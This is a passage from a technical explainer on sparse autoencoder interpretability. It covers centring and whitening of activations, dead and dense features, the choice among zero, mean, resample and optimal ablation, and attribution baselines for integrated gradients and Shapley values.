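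Another test used a separate protein model to measure how similar the inputs that most strongly activate a feature are to one another. Centring doubled the number of ESM3 features that scored above 0.5, but it more than tripled the number that scored above zero, from about 1,400 to 5,000. Coherent features, though more numerous, therefore seem to have made up a smaller proportion of the active ones.

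The clearest evidence about the features' content comes from artificial data, which the researchers built from known directions. They compared each true direction with the most similar direction in the dictionary. With an offset of $\gamma = 40$, the average cosine was 0.97 for centred SAEs and 0.38 for uncentred ones. An uncentred dictionary can therefore contain wrong directions as well as too few working features, at least when the offset is this large. None of these tests removed a feature from a real network to see whether its output depended on that feature.

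### When centring is not enough

Simon and colleagues report in their paper that on Evo1, a model of genomes, centring reduced the share of dead features at the start of training from 96% to 73%, and that about 58% were still dead after training. Their lay summary for a conference website, however, says that centring eliminated dead features in every model they tested.

The cause is the shape of the data around its centre. Principal components describe this shape as a set of perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the data vary along them. In the Evo1 layer the researchers studied, 4 of the 4,096 components accounted for 99% of the variance. Features with substantial weight on those components have scores that range widely, while most other features' scores stay near zero. If one feature's score ranges from −10 to 10 and another's only from −1 to 1, the second rarely reaches the top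 $k$, even though both average zero, and it never does if the two scores rise and fall together.

A milder form of the same problem occurred in the first layers of four other models, where 21–26% of features were dead at the start despite centring. The middle layers, where people more often train SAEs, were unaffected.

PCA whitening removes this imbalance. It subtracts the mean, rotates the activations so that each principal component becomes a coordinate, and rescales every coordinate to a variance of 1. After whitening, no features were dead at the start on any of the 19 models. Rescaling Evo1's activations without rotating them first left 49% of features dead, because the coordinates were still correlated.

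Whitening shifts the origin and also rescales the activations so that every direction has equal variance. If an SAE trains on whitened activations with the usual loss, a direction that originally had a thousandth of another's variance counts just as much towards the reconstruction error. The SAE may then use features to represent noise.

Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, avoided part of this problem by reversing the whitening before computing the reconstruction error, so only the encoding and the sparsity penalty used whitened coordinates. They tested one layer each of Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. When they classified texts by the activity of a single feature, whitening raised average accuracy from about 0.76 to 0.81 for ReLU SAEs and from 0.75 to 0.81 for TopK SAEs.

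They also ran two tests that involved removing features. In the first, they removed features for an irrelevant cue, such as a person's gender, from a classifier of professions, and the average score of the ReLU SAEs rose from 0.18 to 0.27. The second tested whether removing the features for one class left other classes unaffected, and the score rose from 0.02 to 0.10. TopK SAEs did not improve significantly on either test. Reconstruction worsened slightly for both types, with explained variance falling by about 0.04.

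These results are more informative than counts of dead features because they concern what features predict and what happens when they are removed. But whitening combines centring with rotation and rescaling, and Sarawatula and Klindt did not train SAEs with centring alone, so their experiment can't separate the effect of centring from that of the other two steps.

Another approach is to leave the data unchanged and start the features in directions where the data vary. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* for the outputs of attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. The variation in these outputs was spread over the equivalent of only about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with about 90% for the residual stream. SAEs trained on activations with fewer effective dimensions had more dead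 features. Combined with a modified optimiser, the method reduced the share of dead features in an SAE with a million features from 87% to below 1%. On Evo1, however, Simon and colleagues found that it worked only if they confined all features to one or two directions at the start, which defeats the purpose of a large dictionary.

Simon and colleagues focused on TopK SAEs, and their results for other designs are less clear. In JumpReLU SAEs, centring reduced the share of dead features from 63% to zero on the image model DINOv2-L and from 68% to zero on Stable Diffusion 3.5. It also left no dead features on AlphaFold3 and Evo1, but more than 640 features were then active on an average input, ten times the target. In a ReLU SAE with a strong sparsity penalty, about 80% of features died during training, even though none were dead at the start. Centring prevents the deaths that an offset causes,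 but features can still die later if the sparsity penalty is too strong or the learning rate is too high.

### Dense features in opposite pairs

Researchers have tended to treat features that fire very often as noise or as a side effect of training. An offset that the centre doesn't cover can produce such features, but Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that many have a different cause. They studied features that fire on more than 10% of tokens, mostly in JumpReLU SAEs trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B.

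Many of these dense features came in pairs that pointed in nearly opposite directions. Sun and colleagues scored pairs of features by multiplying the cosine between their encoder directions by the cosine between their decoder directions. For exact opposites, both cosines are −1, so the score is 1. Most features that fired on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9 with a partner. The pattern also appeared in TopK SAEs and in GPT-2.

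Dorrell's result for data on a line would lead us to expect such pairs if the activations vary in both directions from the centre.

Moving the centre can change the number of features, how often they fire, and their natural labels, even though the network's representation stays the same. Suppose that a network represents a token's position in a text of 1,000 tokens as a distance along one direction. With the centre at position 500, one feature fires in the second half of the text and its opposite fires in the first half, so a person might label them "late in the text" and "early in the text". With the centre at position 0, a single feature fires on nearly every token, and its strength is the number of tokens so far. With the centre at position 1,000, the only feature points the other way, and its strength is the number of tokens remaining.

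The algebra also suggests how to recognise a dense feature that a better centre would remove. For a feature with strength $z$ and direction $d$, and any constant $c$,

$$b + z d = (b + c d) + (z - c) d.$$

Moving the centre by $c d$ therefore reduces the strength needed in that direction by $c$ on every input. If the strength is always exactly $c$, nothing remains and the feature is unnecessary. If it varies between 98 and 102, moving the centre by $100d$ removes nearly all of it, and a threshold may remove the rest. If it varies between 0 and 200, the same move produces a pair of opposite features. The result depends on how much the strength varies compared with its average, which can't be determined from the firing frequency alone.

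### Which dense features a better centre would remove

To test whether training creates dense features regardless of the data, Sun and colleagues trained an SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, identified the subspace that its dense features span, and set every activation vector's component in that subspace to zero. A new SAE trained on the altered activations learned far fewer dense features. When they instead removed a subspace spanned by the same number of non-dense features, the dense features reappeared in the new SAE. The results were the same for SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 features.

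The experiment shows that dense features depend on something in the activations, but not that they represent information that differs between inputs. Setting a subspace to zero removes any constant offset in it along with the variation, so any dense features that only compensated for a badly placed centre would also have disappeared. Replacing the subspace with its average value would separate the two explanations, because it would remove the variation but keep the offset.

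There is some evidence that the centre is involved. An earlier workshop abstract, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, reports that dense features are unusually similar in direction to the SAE's bias vector. Sun and colleagues also found a group of frequently firing features that lie along the decoder bias $b$, which is the centre. These features are the best candidates for removal by a better centre. If one points the same way as $b$ and has a nearly constant strength, $b$ is too short. An opposite pair along $b$ would mean that the activations vary in that direction, which no single centre could account for. But the comparison ignored the sign of the cosine and how much the strengths varied, so it does not distinguish these cases.

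Other dense features track a token's position, which changes throughout the text. Sun and colleagues took 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens each and compared the activations along each dense feature's direction with the distance from the start of the text, from the last line break, and from the last full stop. They classed a feature as a position feature if the rank correlation was above 0.4 or below -0.4. Features for position within a sentence or paragraph were common before layer 10, and features for position in the whole text appeared throughout the model. Extra line breaks that the researchers inserted for formatting did not affect the paragraph feature they examined. A fixed vector cannot represent a quantity that varies like this, although a different centre could change whether one feature or two represent it. These findings don't establish how the model uses position.

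Sun and colleagues tested how one opposite pair in layer 25 affects the model's output. The pair's activity correlated strongly with the entropy of the model's prediction, which is high when many next tokens seem about equally likely. Entropy fell when they held the activation along the pair's direction at the value of the decoder bias. Much of this effect disappeared when they also kept the model's final rescaling step from responding to the change. The direction therefore seems to help set how confident the model is. Because the replacement value was the decoder bias, the test measured the direction's causal effect relative to the SAE's centre.

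Some dense features have no fixed label. In one text, a pair of opposite features in layer 12 seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for its buyer, and in another it separated healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues steered the model along 11 such pairs and used another language model to classify which feature's text each continuation resembled. The classification was unclear in 2–5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 53–80% when they came from other texts. The features may track whichever topic is current, in which case a label based on one text would be wrong for the next, however well the centre was placed.

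Sun and colleagues' categories cover fewer than half of the dense features. They suspect that some of the others mix several sparse features together. The workshop abstract also reports that SAEs trained from different random starts learned the same dense subspace but different individual features within it, so the subspace may be a better object of study than any single dense feature.

Dense features also don't always form opposite pairs. In April 2025, Anthropic examined the 10 densest features of a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts the outputs of later layers instead of reconstructing its own input. It found plausible interpretations for six of them, including features for commas and line breaks, but no opposite pairs. Two features with roughly complementary meanings, one for tokens unlikely to end a sentence and one for possible endings, had a cosine similarity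 of only −0.14. The argument that a line through the centre leads to opposite pairs depends on having to reconstruct that line, which a transcoder doesn't have to do.

Researchers can also reduce the number of dense features without moving the centre. The usual JumpReLU penalty depends on the average number of active features, so it penalises one feature that fires on half of all tokens as much as 50 features that each fire on 1%. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind added a term that grows with the square of each feature's firing frequency. This largely eliminated features that fire on more than about 10% of tokens and made reconstruction only slightly worse. Interpretability scores, weighted by how often each feature fires, stayed about the same or improved. Smith and colleagues were still unsure whether removing dense features was the right goal, since some might represent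 something real, and the new penalty might only have split them into several rarer features that are just as hard to interpret.

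## Removing a feature: zero, average, sampled or optimal value

A feature that fires often may still have no influence on the network's output. Researchers test for influence by ablation, which means replacing the feature's activation with a reference value. If the feature is active on most inputs, the result can depend heavily on the value they choose.

### Every ablation is an edit along one direction

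A feature with strength $z$ and decoder direction $d$ adds $z d$ to the reconstruction. If a researcher replaces $z$ with a reference value $r$, the feature adds $r d$ instead, so the activation vector changes by

$$(r - z)\,d.$$

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) writes both zero and mean ablation this way. In the toy SAE from the first section, feature 1 has the direction (1, 0), a strength of 2 on the vector (13, 4), and an average strength of 0.5. Zero ablation lowers the first coordinate by 2, and mean ablation lowers it by 1.5. Resample ablation raises it by 1 if feature 1 has a strength of 3 on the other input.

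Researchers apply the edit to two different starting vectors. Guo and colleagues add it to the network's original activation vector, so whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct stays in place. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) first replace the vector with the SAE's reconstruction, then measure the additional damage from setting a feature to zero. The same edit can have different effects in the two setups because the rest of the network starts from a different vector.

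Replacing a feature's strength $z$ with a constant $r$ gives the same reconstruction as moving the centre by $r d$, as in the previous section, and then setting the remaining strength to zero. Mean ablation therefore moves the centre by the feature's average strength times $d$ and removes the variation around that average.

*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) compares the effects of removing matching features from two SAEs with different random seeds. It uses ablation "because it has no strength to tune". That is true once $r$ is fixed at zero, but in the toy example, changing $r$ from 0 to 0.5 makes the edit a quarter smaller.

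### What zero and mean ablation measure on average

Let $g$ be the output's sensitivity along $d$, meaning how much the output changes per unit of a small movement in that direction. The output could be the log-probability of the correct next token, for example. If we ignore curvature, the effect of an ablation on one input is $(r - z)g$. Both $z$ and $g$ vary between inputs, and for a constant $r$ the average effect is

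$$E[(r - z)g] = (r - E[z])\,E[g] - \text{Cov}(z, g).$$

The covariance is positive if the output tends to be more sensitive on inputs where the feature is stronger. Setting $r$ to zero or to the feature's average gives

$$\text{zero ablation:}\quad -E[z]\,E[g] - \text{Cov}(z, g)$$

$$\text{mean ablation:}\quad -\text{Cov}(z, g).$$

Guo and colleagues derive the same split, with each term summed over token positions. Zero ablation combines the effect of the feature's average level with the effect of its variation, while mean ablation includes only the effect of its variation.

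Suppose a feature has an average strength of 5, and the output rises by 0.1 per unit of strength on every input. Zero ablation lowers the output by 0.5 on average. Mean ablation raises the output on some inputs and lowers it on others, but leaves the average unchanged because the covariance between strength and sensitivity is zero. A researcher who averaged these signed effects would conclude that the feature did nothing, while averaging their absolute sizes would show that its variation matters.

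For a single token position, Guo and colleagues give the size of the covariance term relative to the other term as

$$|\text{corr}(z, g)| \times \text{CV}(z) \times \text{CV}(g),$$

where CV is the standard deviation divided by the absolute value of the mean. A feature that is either off or at one fixed height has a CV of about 10 if it is on for 1% of inputs, but only 0.23 if it is on for 95%. Take a correlation of 0.5 and a sensitivity with a CV of 1, and suppose both terms have the same sign. Zero ablation then has 1.2 times the average effect of mean ablation for the rare feature, and nearly 10 times for the common one.

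These formulas are approximations because the output's sensitivity to the feature can change as the feature's strength moves to its replacement value. In an example adapted from Guo and colleagues, a feature has strength 0 or 2 with equal probability, and the output is $z^2/4$. The formulas predict average changes of −1 for zero ablation and −0.5 for mean ablation, but the true changes are half as large. In tests on four language models, similar estimates, calculated separately for each prompt, had the right sign for 91–97% of single-feature ablations that had any effect.

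### When the choice between zero and the mean matters

Consider again a feature that is either off or at a fixed height $h$, and let $p$ be the share of inputs on which it is on. Zero ablation changes its strength by $h$ on those inputs and by nothing elsewhere, so the average squared edit is $p h^2$. The feature's average strength is $p h$. Mean ablation therefore lowers the strength by $(1 - p)h$ where the feature was on and raises it by $p h$ where it was off, which gives

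$$p(1 - p)^2 h^2 + (1 - p)p^2 h^2 = p(1 - p)h^2.$$

The average squared edit under zero ablation is thus $1/(1 - p)$ times as large:

| Feature is on for | Zero ablation, in units of $h^2$ | Mean ablation, in units of $h^2$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 1.01 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.09 | 1.11 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.0475 | 20 |

Zero and mean ablation make edits of almost the same size for a typical sparse feature, but very different edits for a dense one.

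If the strength varies while the feature is on, the ratio is $1 + E[z]^2/\text{Var}(z)$, which depends on both how often the feature fires and how strongly. The previous section compared two features that are always on, one with strengths between 98 and 102 and the other between 0 and 200. If the strengths are spread evenly over these ranges, the ratio is about 7,500 for the first and 4 for the second.

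Zero ablation changes only the inputs on which a feature fires, whereas mean ablation also turns the feature on, at its mean value, wherever it was off. If the feature is on 1% of the time, mean ablation raises it by only $0.01h$ on the inputs where it was off. This accounts for 1% of the total squared edit, although these increases can build up when a researcher ablates thousands of features together. If the feature is on 95% of the time, 95% of the squared edit comes from adding the feature to the few inputs where it was off, raising it from zero to $0.95h$.

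### Taking the value from another input

Resample ablation takes the replacement from the feature's strengths on other inputs, and researchers differ in which strengths they allow. Delisle and Tan use three rules:

- Marginal resampling replaces the strength at every token with a random draw from all of the feature's strengths, including the zeros.
- Support-preserving resampling leaves zeros unchanged and replaces each positive strength with another positive strength of the same feature.
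- Position-stratified resampling does the same, but draws from tokens at a similar distance from the start of the text. The first two tokens each have their own group, and later groups are wider.

For each feature, 16 values were drawn from articles not used to measure the damage. The table compares the first two rules with zero and mean ablation.

| Method | Question it answers | Average squared edit for an on/off feature |
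|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | What if the feature were off? | $p h^2$ |
| Mean ablation | What if the feature stopped varying? | $p(1 - p)h^2$ |
| Marginal resampling | What if the feature's strength came from another input? | $2p(1 - p)h^2$ |
| Support-preserving resampling | What if the feature fired on the same tokens, but with other strengths? | 0 |

Marginal resampling replaces the feature's value with one that is independent of the input and has the same average. If curvature is negligible, the average effect is therefore $-\text{Cov}(z, g)$, as for mean ablation. But the average squared edit is twice as large as for mean ablation, because the replacement varies as much as the original value.

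Suppose a feature for French text is on at 100 of 10,000 tokens. Marginal resampling turns it off at about 99 of them and turns it on, at full strength, at about 99 others. The measured damage then comes both from removing the feature from French text and from adding it to text in other languages.

Support-preserving resampling avoids these insertions but keeps all the information about where the feature fires. If the feature always fires at the same strength, every replacement equals the original, so the test would show no effect even if the network depended entirely on the feature as a switch. If the strength varies, the average effect is approximately $-p\,\text{Cov}(z, g \mid z > 0)$, which includes only the variation among tokens where the feature fires. Delisle and Tan found that the two kinds of resampling can identify very different features as the most important.

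### Which inputs go into the average

The effect of mean ablation depends on which inputs are averaged. Suppose the French feature has a strength of 10 on every token of French text and 0 on everything else, and 0.5% of the tokens in a general collection of text are French. The feature's average is 0.05 over the general collection, but 10 over the French texts. On a French page, mean ablation with the general average lowers the strength by 9.95, almost as much as zero ablation does, while mean ablation with the French average leaves it at 10.

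The covariance depends on the collection in the same way. In the mixed collection, the feature's strength differs between French and other text, so it can vary together with the output's sensitivity. In French text alone, the strength is constant, so the covariance is zero. The average effect of zero ablation then equals $-E[z]E[g]$, the term that mean ablation drops. Replacing a feature with its average over examples of one task therefore preserves whatever those examples have in common, even if the network needs it for the task.

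The effect of mean ablation also depends on whether the average is taken over all positions or separately for each one. If a feature fires at strength 10 on the first token of every 100-token text and nowhere else, its average over all positions is 0.1, so mean ablation removes nearly all of it. With a separate average for each position, the replacement at the first token is 10, so ablation leaves the feature unchanged.

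Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, used a separate average for each position when they ablated parts of GPT-2 small. Their test sentences describe one named person giving something to another, and the model has to complete each sentence with the receiver's name. Because the sentences varied in length, the average at the last position of the longest one would have come from that sentence alone, and ablating a component there would have left its value unchanged. Li and Janson therefore pooled all positions beyond the length of the shortest sentence.

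They also left the padding token at the start of each text unchanged under zero ablation. Its activations are the same for every text, and the network may read from it when no other token carries a strong signal. Setting them to zero would have damaged the network without removing any information about the text.

### The same ablation can be weak on one input and strong on another

A replacement that is neutral on average can be far from neutral on a particular input. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, measured this on a task in which language models judge whether a statement is true. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed in a single fact, and intervened on individual neurons and similar directions rather than on SAE features. If a neuron has the value $a$ on one statement and $a'$ on its partner, the midpoint is $m = (a + a')/2$, and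 replacing $a$ with $v$ gives a dose of

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}.$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron's value unchanged, and a dose of −1 gives it the partner's value. A dose of 0 puts it halfway between the two, so the neuron no longer distinguishes the original from its partner.

Suppose a neuron has the value 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, and its average over the dataset is 2.5. We can measure its signal for "true" or "false" by how far its value is above or below the midpoint, 2. On the true statement, mean ablation changes the value from 3 to 2.5, which leaves half of the signal for "true". Zero ablation changes it to 0, which gives a signal for "false" twice as strong as the false statement itself produces. If the two values are 2.1 and 1.9 instead, and the average is still 2.5, mean ablation makes the signal for "true" five times as strong, and zero ablation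 gives a signal for "false" 20 times as strong as the false statement's.

On a balanced dataset, the overall average is close to the midpoint of a typical pair, so mean ablation is neutral on average. The dose is still large for pairs with a small difference, because the formula divides by that difference. The same arithmetic applies to the strength of an SAE feature.

### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson propose choosing the constant that does the least damage:

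$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; E\big[L(M(x, a),\, M(x))\big].$$

Here $M(x)$ is the model's normal output, $M(x, a)$ is its output when the component has the value $a$, and $L$ measures the difference between the two, in this case with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. No formula gives $a^*$ for a real network, so the constant is first set to the mean and then improved by gradient descent.

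They argue that an ablation can do damage in two ways. It deletes information that the component carried about the input, and it may also insert false information, which they call spoofing. Suppose a classifier has two possible inputs with different labels, and relies entirely on one component to tell them apart. If the classifier handled the missing information sensibly, it would assign 50% to each label, and the resulting KL divergence of about 0.69 would measure the loss of information. If the component instead takes its value from the other input, the classifier is certain of the wrong label, and this spoofing makes the divergence infinite.

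Zero, mean, marginal resample and optimal ablation all delete everything the component carried about the input, since the replacement value doesn't depend on the input. Li and Janson conclude that if one of them does more damage than another, spoofing must account for the excess. Optimal ablation uses the constant that does the least damage, so it can't do more damage than zero or mean ablation. It can't do more than resampling either, because the damage from resampling is an average over constants.

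The comparison covered all 156 attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small. An MLP block is the part of a layer that processes each token separately. The comparison also included counterfactual ablation, which takes the replacement from the same sentence with different names. The third column shows the damage from optimal ablation divided by the damage from each method, for the median component.

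| Method | Average damage (KL) | Optimal ablation's share | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 18% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 89% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

Optimal ablation had to score lower than zero, mean and resample ablation, so only the size of the gap is informative. Its high rank correlation with counterfactual ablation is separate evidence for it, because counterfactual replacements come from nearly identical sentences and should rarely introduce misleading information.

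Li and Janson did not test SAE features. The gaps may be smaller for them, because a feature has only its strength to optimise, while an attention head in GPT-2 small has 64 numbers at each position.

In simple cases, optimal ablation is equivalent to one of the older methods. Li and Janson show that the mean is the best constant if the output is linear in the component, the loss is the squared error, and the output's sensitivity is independent of the component's value. If the loss is the absolute error and the sensitivity is constant, the best value is the median, which is zero for any feature that fires on fewer than half of the inputs.

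### Damage that an ablation can hide

If the sensitivity depends on the feature's strength, optimal ablation can miss damage that the other methods detect. Suppose a feature fires at strength 10 on 1% of tokens, and a second feature fires on exactly the same tokens. A later layer passes the first feature's strength to the output only where the second feature is on.

On the tokens where the feature fires, zero ablation changes the output from 10 to 0, and mean ablation changes it to 0.1. Optimal ablation shows no damage, because the optimal constant is 10, which preserves the output on those tokens, and nothing uses the feature on other tokens.

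Whether this is a mistake depends on the question being asked. Li and Janson ask how well the model could perform without the information in a component, and here the second feature supplies the same information. To find out what happens when the first feature's contribution disappears, a researcher needs zero ablation.

Li and Janson acknowledge a related risk that the optimal constant may activate mechanisms the model did not previously use for the task. They consider this unlikely for complex tasks because dormant mechanisms would waste the model's capacity. But *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes roughly this kind of redundancy in Chinchilla 7B, a language model. When the researchers disabled one attention layer, another increased its effect and partly compensated. A common explanation for such backups is dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, but Chinchilla's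 developers had not used it. The backup exists even though, as the paper remarks, it looks like a waste of parameters, so an argument from efficiency does not rule out dormant mechanisms.

In every kind of ablation, the rest of the model can compensate for the removed part, so the remaining damage understates what that part was doing. Ahmad and colleagues argue that this can happen without a backup switching on, because some later neurons already counteract a signal in the intact model. When the signal weakens, they counteract it less, which makes up for part of the loss. One such neuron in Gemma 2 9B lowered the score of the correct verdict by 2.1 in the intact model, but raised it by up to 3.9 when the researchers reversed the signal strongly enough.

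Between doses of −1 and 1, these contributions changed roughly linearly with the dose. Ahmad and colleagues examined 81 later directions, of which 68 responded reliably to the signal, and 52 of those opposed it. The proportion may not be typical, because they had selected directions associated with words for truth and falsehood. If the pattern holds for SAE features, removing the same feature with different reference values would produce different amounts of compensation, and so hide different amounts of damage. *The Hydra Effect* recommends examining how later parts of the network change, as well as the total effect on the output.

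### Is zero unnatural and the mean natural?

For most SAE features, zero is by far the most common strength, because so few features are active on any one token. Zero is therefore a more typical replacement value than the mean. A common argument for mean ablation is the opposite, that the mean is typical whereas zero may be a value the network never encounters.

A sparse feature may never take its mean value. Suppose a JumpReLU feature has a threshold of 1 and fires at strength 5 on 1% of tokens. Its average strength is 0.05, but its encoder can't produce values between 0 and 1. Averages of whole vectors can be just as unusual. If a layer represented the days of the week as evenly spaced points on a circle, their average would be the centre, which doesn't correspond to any day.

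The argument is stronger for always-on features and for whole components such as attention heads, whose outputs may never be close to zero. In Li and Janson's experiment on GPT-2 small, zero ablation did about 44% more damage on average than mean ablation.

Earlier experiments on image networks had the opposite result. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) compared the two methods on convolutional networks trained to classify small photographs. The researchers ablated more and more feature maps, each of which is the output of one filter across the whole image, by setting them either to zero or to their means, with a separate mean for each point of each map. Setting them to zero was significantly less damaging. A likely reason is that these networks applied ReLU after every layer but the last, which made exact zeros common, though the paper did not test this explanation.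 These networks are very different from current language models, but the result shows that using the mean is not always less damaging than using zero.

Training can also make zero a natural value for a removed component. Li and Janson point out that a network trained with dropout learns to treat a zero as a missing component, which removes most of the spoofing. But retraining produces a different network, and dropout encourages it to spread the same computation over many components, which makes each one's role harder to identify.

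Even a common value can be unnatural when combined with the other values. For example, a feature for French is usually zero, but rarely when dozens of other features indicate French text. Li and Janson note that a neuron's value can usually be recovered almost exactly from the other neurons in its layer, so nearly any replacement creates a combination that the network has never processed. One remedy is to draw the replacement only from inputs where all the other values match. But if those values almost determine the one being replaced, the replacement will nearly equal the original and the ablation will remove almost nothing.

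## Attribution baselines and Shapley values: contributions relative to what?

When a researcher removes features one at a time, the separate effects may not sum to the effect of removing them all. Suppose a model's output is the product of two feature strengths, 2 and 3. Setting either feature to zero lowers the output from 6 to 0, so each feature seems to account for all 6, and the two effects sum to 12. Attribution methods avoid this by dividing a fixed total, the difference between the output on the actual input and the output at the baseline, so every share depends on the choice of baseline.

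Most research on baselines concerns model inputs, such as the pixels of an image or the columns of a table. The same formulas apply to SAE features if we treat the output as a function of their activations.

### Integrated gradients

A gradient measures the rate at which the output changes when one input changes very slightly. It can be zero even for an input that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$. The output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays there. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although changing $x$ to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

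Their method, integrated gradients, collects the gradients along the whole straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input $x$. The contribution of input $i$ is

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

The bracket is the distance between the input and its baseline value, and the integral is the average gradient along the line. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the contribution is 1.

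The contributions always add up to the change in the output:

$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x').$$

This property, completeness, follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Each small step along the line changes the output by the sum of each input's gradient times the distance that input moved, and adding up the steps gives the whole change. Researchers approximate the integral with an average over a finite number of points, and they use completeness to check the approximation. If the contributions don't add up to the expected total, they use more points.

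Completeness holds for any baseline. If $F(x')$ is close to zero, the contributions add up to nearly the whole output, so a reader can almost ignore the baseline when interpreting them. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore recommend a baseline with a score near zero, such as a black image for an image classifier. They justify using a baseline by arguing that people who blame a cause compare what happened with what would have happened without it. But a neural network needs a number for every input, so a researcher has to choose one to represent absence.

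### Black pixels and other blind spots

If an input equals its baseline value, the bracket in the formula is zero, so the contribution is zero however steep the gradient is. With a black baseline, black pixels therefore get no credit. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gives the example of a photograph of a killer whale, where integrated gradients left out the black parts of the animal. With a baseline of another colour, pixels of that colour get no credit instead.

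They also describe a model that predicts a patient's risk from measurements including blood sugar. A blood sugar level of 0 would be fatal, but if the baseline is also 0, the method attributes none of the high predicted risk to blood sugar.

Sturmfels and colleagues compared four alternatives to a single colour:

| Baseline | How to build it | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum distance | Give each pixel the allowed value farthest from its actual one | It carries a lot of information about the original image |
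| Blurred | Blur the original image | Pixels that resemble their neighbours hardly change, so they get little credit |
| Uniform | Give each pixel a random value from the allowed range | Some pixels match their baseline by chance |
| Gaussian | Add random noise to the original image | Some pixels match their baseline by chance |

Averaging the contributions over many random baselines reduces the effect of chance matches. One version, expected gradients, uses other images from the training data as baselines, and the contributions add up to $F(x)$ minus the average output over those images.

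To compare the baselines, Sturmfels and colleagues ranked the pixels of 1,000 correctly classified images by their contributions and replaced the highest-ranked pixels first. If a ranking is good, the score for the correct class should fall quickly. Training images and uniform noise did better than most other baselines. The blurred baseline did just as well when the test replaced pixels by blurring them. In another test, which covered a box around the centre of the highlighted area, all the baselines did about equally well, and only slightly better than random noise. The researchers did not name a best baseline.

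### Shifting the input without changing the model

A contribution can also change when nothing about the model's behaviour does. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, trained a network to recognise handwritten digits from pixels that ran from 0 for black to 1 for white. They then built a second network for the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so that black was −1 and white was 0. The only other change was to the biases of the first layer. For a neuron with weights $w$ and a shift $m$, the new bias is

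$$b_2 = b_1 - w \cdot m,$$

which cancels the shift:

$$w \cdot (x + m) + b_2 = w \cdot x + b_1.$$

The two networks give the same output for every image and have the same gradients. Integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline nevertheless produced different contributions for the two, as did the simpler method of multiplying each gradient by the input. Plain gradients did not change, since they involve no comparison point.

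The contributions differed because a vector of zeros is a black image for one network and a white image for the other. When Kindermans and colleagues set every baseline pixel to the lowest value in the data, the baseline was black in both encodings and the contributions matched. This rule failed when they added a checkerboard pattern to every image and adjusted the biases to compensate. The baseline was still a uniform image, so the difference between image and baseline now included the checkerboard, which then appeared in the contributions.

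If the baseline moves by the same vector as the input, the contributions stay the same. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) lists this property as affine scale invariance, which also covers stretching the inputs. The experiments of Kindermans and colleagues therefore show that "zero" does not identify a baseline until we know what zero stands for, not that integrated gradients is inconsistent.

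The compensating bias has the same form as $b_{\text{enc}} - Wb$, the encoder bias that lets an SAE skip subtracting $b$ from its input. Using this bias instead of the subtraction leaves the code unchanged, so contributions calculated from the code don't change either.

Moving the decoder's centre by $c\,d$, where $d$ is a feature's direction, lowers the strength needed from that feature by $c$. The all-zero code then stands for $b + c\,d$ instead of $b$. A researcher who uses it as the baseline before and after the move is therefore comparing against two different points, like someone who compares a digit first with a black image and then with a white one. Keeping the old comparison point would require setting the feature's baseline strength to $-c$, which a standard SAE can't produce if $c$ is positive.

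### Shapley values

An older way of dividing a total comes from game theory. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, explain it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. Let $v(S)$ be the profit when the group $S$ works. What one more employee adds may depend on who is already there, so the Shapley value averages the addition over every order in which the employees could arrive:

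$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ employees. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ arrive before employee $i$.

A feature can't stay at home, because the model needs a value for it. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, therefore define baseline Shapley, in which absent features take their baseline values:

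$$v(S) = F(x_S;\, x'_{N \setminus S}).$$

The features in $S$ keep their actual values, and all others take their values from the baseline $x'$. Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the output for all $2^n$ combinations, which is impossible for a large dictionary, so researchers estimate them from a sample of combinations. Integrated gradients is related to an extension of the Shapley value to continuous quantities, but it needs only the points on the straight line between the baseline and the actual values.

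### What the baseline does in a linear model

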